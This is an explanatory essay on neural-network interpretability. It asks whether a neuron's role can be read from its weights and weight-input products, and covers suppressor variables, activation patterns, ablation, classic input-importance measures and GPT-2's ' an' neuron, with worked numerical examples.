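# Can a neuron's role be read from its weights?

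## What a weight-input product measures

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to each of its inputs, until the network does its task well. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its answers, and unlike neuroscientists, they can inspect every weight. Instead of running the network on thousands of examples to find out what a neuron does, a researcher can look at the neuron's weights alone, or multiply each weight by the input it acts on, and sort neurons into roles by the result. How far to trust that sorting depends on what the multiplication measures.

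### One neuron, three inputs

For a neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the whole computation is

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad a = f(z).$$

The inputs change with every example, while the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ are fixed after training. The sum $z$ is the pre-activation, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function that turns it into the neuron's output, or activation, $a$. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron without a bias whose inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and whose weights are 0.34, -0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

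The unweighted inputs $x_i$ form the raw influence pattern, which shows how strongly each feature is present in a given example. Multiplying each input by its weight gives a weight-input product, $w_ix_i$. A neuron's products plus its bias add up exactly to its pre-activation. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, arrange a whole layer's products in a matrix with one row per neuron, so each row sums to that neuron's pre-activation minus the bias.

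Here is a neuron with a bias of zero in which the products and the raw pattern disagree about nearly everything:

| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | -1.0 | -0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The order of the inputs is 1, 2, 3 by raw strength but 2, 3, 1 by size of product, and input 2 now counts against the neuron's firing. The sum is -0.02, so the ReLU outputs zero.

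The products divide up the pre-activation but not the activation. The neuron above outputs zero, and it still does if input 1 is set to zero, which lowers the sum to -0.2, or if input 3 is, which lowers it to -0.32. Only removing input 2 changes the output, raising it to 0.48. With a bias of 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.08. Removing either input 1 or input 3 then reduces the output to zero, a loss of 0.08 in both cases, even though input 3's product is about two-thirds larger than input 1's.

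### Distorted compared with what?

In the table above, input 1 is nine times as strong as input 3 but has the smallest product of all. The inputs represent what is present in an example, and the trained weights magnify faint inputs, shrink strong ones and reverse signs. One can therefore argue that ranking inputs by product distorts the picture of the example, and that a classification of neurons based on such rankings inherits the distortion.

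But the products can only "distort" relative to some true pattern. The raw pattern is the right reference for someone who wants to know what is in the example, and the products are then irrelevant. If the aim is to learn what moved this neuron's pre-activation, the products are the answer, and the raw pattern is misleading because it ranks first the input that contributed least. The raw pattern also depends on the units of measurement, while the products do not. Neither list settles what the neuron encodes, because training can give a large weight to an input that carries no information about the target (a suppressor variable) when that input cancels noise in another.

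A weight-input product measures an input's contribution relative to zero. The 0.18 for input 1 is how much the neuron's weighted sum changes when that input goes from zero to 0.9. If input 1 is 0.9 on every example, its product is constant and acts as a bias, so it can't explain why the neuron fires on some examples and not others. If we measured input 1 from its average instead of from zero, it would contribute nothing.

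Some evidence suggests that the reshaping carries information of its own. For each ImageNet picture, Khaitan and Banerjee marked which products in a layer were large relative to their row's sum, then compared the resulting patterns between classes. In the image classifier InceptionV3, the average divergence between classes was 0.365 after ordinary training, compared with 0.008 in the untrained network and 0.012 in a copy trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Measures built from activations without the weights showed no such consistent pattern. The products themselves also showed none when the researchers averaged them over a class, so the result applies only to the thresholded version.

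### What counts as an input in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, and a neuron's inputs in a transformer are less tidy than three named features. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long vector, its embedding, which begins the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP or feedforward block, which holds the neurons. Both blocks read from the stream and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the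 higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP block as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A neuron therefore has two weight vectors. Its row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$, the input weights, determines which states of the stream activate it. Its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$, the output weights, is the vector it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. The $\mathbf{x}$ in the formula is the stream after LayerNorm, a step that centres the vector, divides it by its standard deviation and applies a learned gain to each coordinate.

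One could compute a weight-input product for every coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$, but the result would mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes: rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model behaves as before. The rotation would alter the individual products and leave their sum alone. A more useful accounting groups the stream by where its contents came from. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the pre-activation as

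$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_s) + b.$$

Here $s$ runs over everything upstream (earlier neurons, dimensions of attention outputs, embeddings, bias terms), $c_s$ is how active that component is, $\mathbf{u}_s$ is the vector it writes, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's input-weight vector with the LayerNorm gain folded in. The dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_s$ acts as a weight between two neurons that may be many layers apart, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual weight". The sum is exact for the run that took place, but the LayerNorm divisor $Z$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component would change $Z$ and therefore every other contribution.

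Knittel and Pfister also tested how much of this the weights alone can predict. For each neuron, they ranked the upstream components (neurons and attention dimensions), kept the top few percent at their real values, and replaced the rest with their averages. They then checked whether the altered pre-activation still separated the tokens on which the neuron was clearly active from the others. Their full score multiplies the squared dot product by the variance of the component's activation. A component that never varies therefore scores zero, which deals with the constant-input problem above. With 5% of components kept, most layers had an area under the ROC curve above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, large and XL, ranking by the dot product alone did almost as well as the full score. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the variance visibly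 improved the results. Ranking by variance alone was markedly worse throughout.

So the weights are a good guide to what drives a neuron's pre-activation, at least in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But the test doesn't cover anything after the pre-activation, and most people who ask about a neuron's role want to know more.

### What people mean by a role

A neuron's "role" often means what makes it fire. Feucht and Bau put the standard question as "what input causes this neuron to fire most strongly?", and a researcher answers it by collecting the examples that activate the neuron most or by synthesising an input that maximises its activation. Input weights and weight-input products are directly relevant to this sense of "role".

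Others mean by "role" what the neuron writes, which depends on its output weights, and the MLP formula doesn't require this to match what the neuron responds to. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature (their word for a neuron or some other direction in the model's internal vectors) that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a label based on only one of them would mislead a reader. They also found, across many features, that descriptions generated from activating examples better predicted what triggers a feature, while descriptions generated from its effect on the vocabulary better predicted what it does to the model's text. The gaps were often large.

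*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses a product score for the writing side too, ranking neurons by activation multiplied by the length of the output-weight vector. It combines the two because activation alone measures only how strongly a neuron responds, and length alone measures only how much influence it could have. This reasoning is sound, but the score measures only the size of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, not whether any later layer uses it.

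That last point concerns another sense of role, which is what changes when the neuron is removed. The answer depends on everything downstream, including whether other neurons do the same job. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) perturbed many units in combination in toy examples and artificial networks. They concluded that, because of downstream transformations, a neuron can be very active yet contribute little, or the reverse.

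### A proposal for sorting neurons quickly

Measuring any of this neuron by neuron is slow. GPT-2 medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 MLP neurons, and a removal test requires running the model again for each neuron on each example. People would understandably like a sign they could compute once and read off.

Clancy (2023), in *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, a question posted to the forum LessWrong, proposed telling neurons' roles apart by how their outputs depend on their inputs. Clancy guessed that neurons which represent something in the input have outputs close to a linear function of their inputs, while neurons which transform the data into a more separable form are strongly nonlinear. Neurons that only pass information along would also look linear, but could be identified because they depend mostly on a single input. Clancy listed candidate measurements,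 including the fit of a linear regression from inputs to output, mutual information, and the Jacobian (the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly), and asked readers where the idea went wrong. Charlie Steiner, the only person to answer, pointed to work by Chris Olah's group on how networks pack features into neurons.

There are reasons to doubt the linearity sign in particular. A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its pre-activation stays positive, so a linearity score depends largely on how often the pre-activation crosses zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that fire on the same inputs in separately trained copies of GPT-2 usually have a clear interpretation. These neurons also have large negative biases and pre-activations that are mostly negative, with occasional large positive spikes. A straight line fits such a neuron badly, so Clancy's test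 would tend to classify some of the clearest feature detectors as "transforming". The pass-along sign has the problem with axes described above, because whether a transformer neuron concentrates on one input depends on what one counts as an input.

### Both ends of a weight

Even a perfectly measured weight can't be interpreted without knowing what it connects. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare interpreting weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The weights are like machine instructions, and an instruction that adds one register to another explains nothing until we know what the registers hold. They ask of any large weight, "But what does the input represent? What about the output?" They call this the problem of contextualization.

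The researchers make the weights readable by first giving each neuron a provisional name, usually through feature visualization, which generates an image that activates the neuron strongly. For one neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, the weights favour window features at the upper positions and wheels at the lower positions, roughly matching the layout of a car. The researchers had to learn what the inputs stood for from activations and images before they could use the weights to explain how the car neuron combines them.

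Context can also change what a connection does. To study neurons that are not in adjacent layers, Voss and colleagues multiply the intervening weights together, leaving out the nonlinear steps. This is misleading for a boundary detector in the same network, which responds equally to a change from coarse to fine texture and a change from fine to coarse. Fine texture on a given side strongly excites or inhibits the neuron, depending on the rest of the picture. These effects travel by separate routes, and their terms cancel in the multiplication, so the combined weight shows almost no influence. Voss and colleagues also look mostly at the largest weights, and say they do not know how much the many small ones matter.

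### Ablation as a check

The usual independent test of a neuron's role is ablation. The researcher runs the network with the neuron's activation held at a fixed value and compares the result with an ordinary run. Feucht and Bau describe a unit that responds to snow in an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. Setting that unit to zero lowers accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. The unit's activations and the effect of removing it both suggest the same role, and neither kind of evidence came from the weights.

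Damaging any part of a network tends to lower its accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each ablation with a control that removes random components of the same number and type. They count only the difference between the two drops as the effect of the chosen set.

Ablating a neuron also requires choosing a replacement value. A neuron whose activation normally hovers around a number other than zero may never produce a zero in ordinary use, so the network's reaction to a zero may be an artefact. The alternative is to substitute the neuron's average. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above in five of the language model families tested, at 0.766 in Gemma, and at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where average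 activations are often well away from zero. A zero-ablation test on a GPT-2 neuron is therefore probably worth repeating with the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that averages can also push a network into unfamiliar states. When the neurons most responsible for language tasks were ablated in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on those tasks fell by 6.2 points with average values and by 19.6 with counterfactual ones. Although the size of the drop depended on the method, both methods showed that ablating neurons belonging to other domains harmed the language tasks far less.

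Removing neurons one at a time can make a neuron look useless if others can take over its role. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, avoid this by removing many different combinations of neurons and averaging each neuron's contribution over them. They compared these contributions with the average size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without any penalty on large weights, the correlation was close to zero. It rose in larger networks, and with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights it was high regardless of the number of neurons. They suggest that this penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, so the neurons left with large weights are the ones the network needs.

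## Simulated data where the right answer is known

Researchers can also use simulated data to check an interpretation of the weights. They choose a rule that connects the inputs to the target, train a model on data generated by that rule, and see whether they can tell from the weights which inputs matter under the rule. Ecologists ran such tests on small networks in the early 2000s because several weight-based scores were in use and gave different answers.

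### Two ways of adding up paths

In a network with one hidden layer, each path from an input to the output goes through one hidden neuron and has two weights, $w_{ij}$ from input $i$ to hidden neuron $j$ and $v_j$ from that neuron to the output. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that a large input weight means little if the next weight on the path is tiny. The early measures therefore multiplied the two weights.

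The method that Garson published in 1991 discards the signs of these products, while the later connection-weight method of Olden and colleagues keeps them. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) gives both formulas:

$$\text{Garson}_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}v_j|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}v_j|}, \qquad \text{Olden}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j.$$

Suppose an input reaches the output by two paths, one with weights 2 and 1, the other with weights 1 and -2. The products of the weights are 2 and -2. Olden's method adds these products to get 0. Garson's method uses their absolute values, which add up to 4 before normalisation. The same input can therefore come last in Olden's ranking and first in Garson's.

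If the hidden neurons are linear, the signed sum is right, because the output is $2x - 2x = 0$ for every $x$ and the input has no effect. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes more generally that in a two-layer linear network one can read the contributions directly from the combined coefficients. Multiplying Olden's sum by the input's value then gives a weight-input product for the whole network.

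However, the connection-weight method ignores all biases and activation functions, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes, and these can undo the cancellation. Give both hidden neurons a ReLU and the second one a bias of -1. The output becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which climbs from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 2. An input with an Olden score of zero now controls the output over part of its range. Deeper networks make matters worse. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on, however large its outgoing weights, and *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* gives this as the reason to expect path products to fail there.

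In Garson's formula, the output weight $v_j$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The formula therefore sums the input's share of the absolute weight entering each hidden neuron, and a hidden neuron that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it.

### The 2004 comparison and a later challenge

An earlier review had compared eight importance measures on a real ecological dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, repeated the comparison using Monte Carlo simulations. They generated many random datasets from numerical relationships they had defined, so they could check each method's ranking of the inputs against the correct one.

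The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were also the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

Eleven years later, Fischer (2015) came to the opposite conclusion in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*. Fischer argued that most of the published comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, ran a new simulation designed to avoid them, and found Garson's method preferable to Olden's in every sample.

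Both results could be right for the data behind them. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of an input, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with path products of 1 and -1. The output depends only on $x$, but Olden's sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 2. Signed sums suit inputs that consistently push the target in one direction, and absolute sums work better for inputs whose effect changes direction. The better method probably depends on how many inputs of each kind a simulation contains. Fischer's paper is about nonlinear regression functions, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

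Both methods are still used in applied research. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* ranks genes with Olden's method, which it describes as reliable, though it also says that the field has no gold standard. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* uses Garson's method. Given the two simulations, neither ranking deserves much trust unless someone has tested the method on simulated data that resemble the real data.

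### A large weight on an uninformative input

Olden and colleagues took their right answer from the data and their scores from the weights. The two can come apart even in a linear model with no hidden neurons and perfect predictions. Stefan Haufe and co-workers made this point in 2014 about the analysis of brain recordings, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate the example. A model has to recover a signal $s$ from two measurements, and an unrelated disturbance $d$ contaminates one of them:

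$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best weights are 1 and -1, because $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly $s$. For $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, the inputs are 6 and 5, the products are 6 and -5, and the output is 1. Judged by its weight or its product, $x_2$ matters about as much as $x_1$. But $x_2$, a suppressor variable, contains only the disturbance, and someone who saw it alone could not guess $s$ better than chance.

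The products in this example depend mostly on the disturbance $d$. If the signal $s$ stays at 1 and $d$ changes to -5, the products become -4 and 5. Both signs have flipped and $x_2$ now has the larger product, though the output is still 1.

Suppressors can arise in ordinary situations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a weight. A doctor who reads the weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that age affects the risk of the disease.

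A suppressor's weight can even exceed that of the informative input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a version in which the target $y$ is 1 or -1, $x_1$ is $y$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is noise only. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. For the best possible classifier,

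$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The values $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, which appear in the paper, give a ratio of -1.01. Some other values make the suppressor's weight more than twice as large as the informative one.

Part of this comes from the units, which don't affect the products. For the same values, the typical (root-mean-square) product for $x_2$ is about 53% of that for $x_1$, and it is always smaller in this model. So the products improve on the bare weights here, but the suppressor's product is zero only when the two noises are uncorrelated.

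### From weights to activation patterns

The remedy that Haufe and co-workers proposed in 2014 turns the question round. The weights specify how to extract the signal from the inputs. To find out where the signal shows up in the inputs, one can measure how each input varies together with the model's output $\hat{s}$:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{s}).$$

The covariance is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relationship. The list of these values is the activation pattern. In the example $\hat{s} = s$, and $s$ and $d$ are independent, so

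$$a_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(s + d,\, s) = \mathrm{Var}(s), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(d,\, s) = 0.$$

The suppressor gets zero. The same result follows from multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which is how one computes the pattern in practice:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(d) & \mathrm{Var}(d) \\ \mathrm{Var}(d) & \mathrm{Var}(d) \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{Var}(s) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

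The bottom row shows why. The disturbance in $x_2$ also reaches the output through $x_1$, with weight 1, and the weight of -1 on $x_2$ cancels it exactly. Dividing the pattern by the variance of the output gives (1, 0), the amounts of $s$ in the two inputs.

The covariance matrix comes from the data, so nobody can compute an activation pattern from the weights alone. The same weights of 1 and -1 would mean something else if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and both related to the target. The model would then be combining two pieces of evidence, one for and one against. Haufe and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that even a linear model has no single interpretation until one knows how its inputs depend on each other.

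### Explanation methods that credit the suppressor

Most explanation methods in current use are more elaborate than reading off weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of them against the minimal requirement that a method should rate an input as important only if that input is statistically related to the target.

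The researchers simulated images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The class signal occupied two blobs on the left side, and a disturbance unrelated to the class covered the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner was therefore useful only for removing the disturbance from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers then measured how well each method's importance scores separated the pixels that carried the class signal from the rest, again using the area under the ROC curve.

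LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one example, levelled off near 0.6, not far above chance. So did two methods that shuffle an input's values and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. Activation patterns and three related methods approached a perfect score. Some methods, including the shuffling ones, gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without any disturbance.

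The algebraic study by Wilming and colleagues explains these results. For the two-input classifier above they derived the score that each method gives the suppressor. Several of the scores turn out to be versions of the suppressor's weight-input product, $w_2x_2$:

| Method | What it measures | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to the input | $w_2$ |
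| LIME | Weight in a local linear fit | roughly proportional to $w_2$ |
| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | Average contribution over combinations of inputs | $w_2x_2$ |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the input's weight becomes zero | variance of $w_2x_2$ |
| Permutation | Rise in squared error when the input's values are shuffled | twice the variance of $w_2x_2$ |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | 0 |
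| FIRM | How much the expected output varies with the input | 0 |
| Marginal plot | Average output at each value of the input | 0 |

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the training data, but using them doesn't guarantee a score of zero. A variant of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still gives the suppressor a non-zero score, which depends on the value of $x_1$.

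Pixel flipping ablates an input, so the table also helps show whether ablation can serve as an independent check. In the example with $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from the correct value, 1, to 6. The test shows that the model needs $x_2$, but it can't show whether $x_2$ carries information about the target. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues object to the common practice of validating explanation methods by ablation. A method that ranks suppressors highly will pass, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

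### PatternLocal and nonlinear models

An activation pattern gives each input one score for the whole dataset. This suits a linear model, but in a nonlinear network an input can matter for some examples and not for others. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore developed PatternLocal. It first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one example. It then computes an activation pattern for that linear model from nearby training examples.

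They demonstrate it on a problem with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$, all independent:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The target is 1 if the two signals have the same sign and -1 otherwise. Since $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1s_2$, a model can solve the problem perfectly, but only by using the suppressor $x_3$. Around any example, the best local weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are proportional to $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. For $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$ they are 2, 1 and -1, so a local method that reports weights gives $x_3$ as much importance as $x_2$. The covariance of $x_3$ with the local output is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(d) - \mathrm{Var}(d) - \mathrm{Var}(d) = 0$, and PatternLocal gives $x_3$ no importance.

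This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method computes them in a neighbourhood. In a very small round neighbourhood, all three inputs vary by about the same amount and almost independently, so the covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and the "pattern" is nearly the original weights. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to contain the correlation that reveals the suppressor, and narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

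The example also shows a problem with the requirement that important inputs be related to the target. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is related to the target on its own, because the sign of one signal is uninformative without the sign of the other. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out the two inputs that carry all the information. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems like this need a different definition.

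PatternLocal's results on larger problems are mixed. One benchmark has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with block shapes hidden in noise. Smoothing the noise makes background pixels informative about the noise covering the shapes, which turns those pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes better than all other methods in most of the nonlinear settings. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they don't use the model.

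For a more realistic test, Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans with artificial lesions. They trained a network to classify the lesions' shape with over 90% accuracy, then compared the importance maps with the true lesion positions. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and what share of it lies outside them. Lower is better for both measures. The researchers computed each one for the full map and for only the parts with importance above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

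| Method | Distance, full map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, full map | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.898 | 0.554 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME and did worse than the edge filter. With the 0.9 threshold, it had the smallest distance of all nine methods. The researchers argue that the threshold is more realistic because people tend to look only at the most important regions. That is reasonable, but even with the threshold, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions. The two gradient-based methods in the table placed less of their importance outside the lesions on average, though this varied very widely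 between images.

The results also call for caution because the researchers tuned the methods' settings by comparing their maps with the known right answers on a separate set of images, and PatternLocal had more settings to tune than most of its competitors. Someone explaining a real diagnosis has no right answers to tune against. PatternLocal clearly removes suppressors in problems built to contain them, but the evidence that it gives better explanations of realistic images is weak.

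### The model does use the suppressor

The suppressor's weight of -1 describes the computation exactly. The model multiplies $x_2$ by -1 and adds the result to its output, which would otherwise be $s + d$. An engineer who deleted $x_2$ because its pattern value was zero would leave $d$ in the output. If "role" means what an input does for the model, $x_2$ has an important role that the activation pattern doesn't show.

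Covariance can also err in the other direction, by reporting structure that is in the data but not in the model. Add a third input to the example, $x_3 = s + e$, where $e$ is fresh noise. The first two inputs already recover $s$ perfectly, so the best weight for $x_3$ is zero. Its covariance with the output is nevertheless $\mathrm{Var}(s)$, as high as for $x_1$. With $s = 1$, $d = 5$, $e = 0.5$ and a signal variance of 1:

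| Input | Weight | Product | Activation pattern | Output if the input is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = s + d$ | 1 | 6 | 1 | -5 |
| $x_2 = d$ | -1 | -5 | 0 | 6 |
| $x_3 = s + e$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (unchanged) |

The pattern gives the maximum score to an input the model doesn't use and zero to an essential one. The weights and the ablation are correct for both inputs.

This objection matters more inside a large network than in a three-input example. Real data contain far more regularities than any model learns to use, and activations inherit many of them because they are computed from the data. A researcher who studies only the activations may find a pattern and name it without noticing that no later weight uses it. To distinguish the model's features from the data's, one has to look at the weights, which show what the model does with its activations.

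The same problem may appear in the simulations. Wilming, Budding and colleagues found that the most accurate methods' explanations of single images closely matched the maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images themselves. They suspect that statistics of the training data dominate these explanations.

Haufe and colleagues accept part of the objection, agreeing that a developer who wants to remove unneeded inputs needs to know which ones the model uses. But they reply that most people want explanations for other purposes, such as discovering what a disease is related to or deciding what to change in the world, and that a list of the inputs in use is misleading for those purposes.

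Whether the model in the example "uses" $x_2$ also depends on what "use" means. The disturbance $d$ affects both measurements, so when it changes in the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the recorded value of $x_2$, the output changes. Ablation makes this kind of edit, which would never occur naturally in this system. The model therefore depends heavily on $x_2$ in one sense, even though its output is completely insensitive to what $x_2$ measures.

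I would not call either side of this dispute mistaken, since the weight and the pattern answer different questions.

Weights and pattern values together sort inputs better than either does alone. In a linear model, an input with a large weight and a pattern value near zero is a suppressor. An input with zero weight and a clear pattern value is informative but unused, like $x_3$. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only inputs with both a nonzero weight and a clear pattern value. This is sensible for finding informative inputs that the model relies on, but it discards the suppressors.

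Haufe and colleagues show why the distinction matters in practice with a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another input so that its output no longer depends on sex. The weight could be the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

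A hidden neuron has the same problem, because its inputs are the outputs of other neurons and may share noise. If a researcher names the neuron after its largest input weight, the name may describe something the neuron subtracts. Comparing the weights with the covariances between each input and the neuron's pre-activation would reveal a pure suppressor. Mixed cases are harder. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues consider a suppressor that also contains a little of the signal, and conclude that its correct importance is unclear, except that it isn't zero.

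## The " an" neuron in GPT-2 and the problem of scale

Suppressors make a neuron's input weights hard to interpret. Its output weights seem easier, at least in a language model, because we can compare them directly with the vocabulary. Miller and Neo (2023) did this in *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2* while investigating how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced.

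### Finding the neuron

"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" studies GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. It was hard to find a prompt on which the model would favour " an" (the space is part of the token). The chosen prompt describes picking a pear from a pear tree, then climbing an apple tree, and stops after the word "picked". The model gives " an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", it predicts " a".

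To locate the components responsible, Miller and Neo used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the lemon prompt, gave one component the activation it had on the apple prompt, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}},$$

where $D$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Patching the entire MLP block in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Patching only neuron 892 in that block recovered 50%, so the block's other neurons contributed nothing on balance.

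This evidence is causal but comes from a single pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The stronger the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and above an activation of about 10 it almost always was. Overall, " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the token occurs 12,000 times in the text.

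The neuron doesn't explain how the model anticipates "apple". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this kind of anticipation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks that imitate a block using more interpretable units called features. When the 14-billion-parameter model has to describe someone who handles financial records, features for "accountant" are active before the article appears, and they activate other features that promote "an". Changing the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect on the article when the researchers froze all the other features. In these models, the choice of article therefore depends on a chain of features, and the output weights of an " an" neuron would show only the last step.

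### Congruence

Miller and Neo noticed that the neuron's output weights closely match the embedding of " an". They call the dot product of the two vectors the neuron's congruence with the token:

$$\text{congruence} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_t.$$

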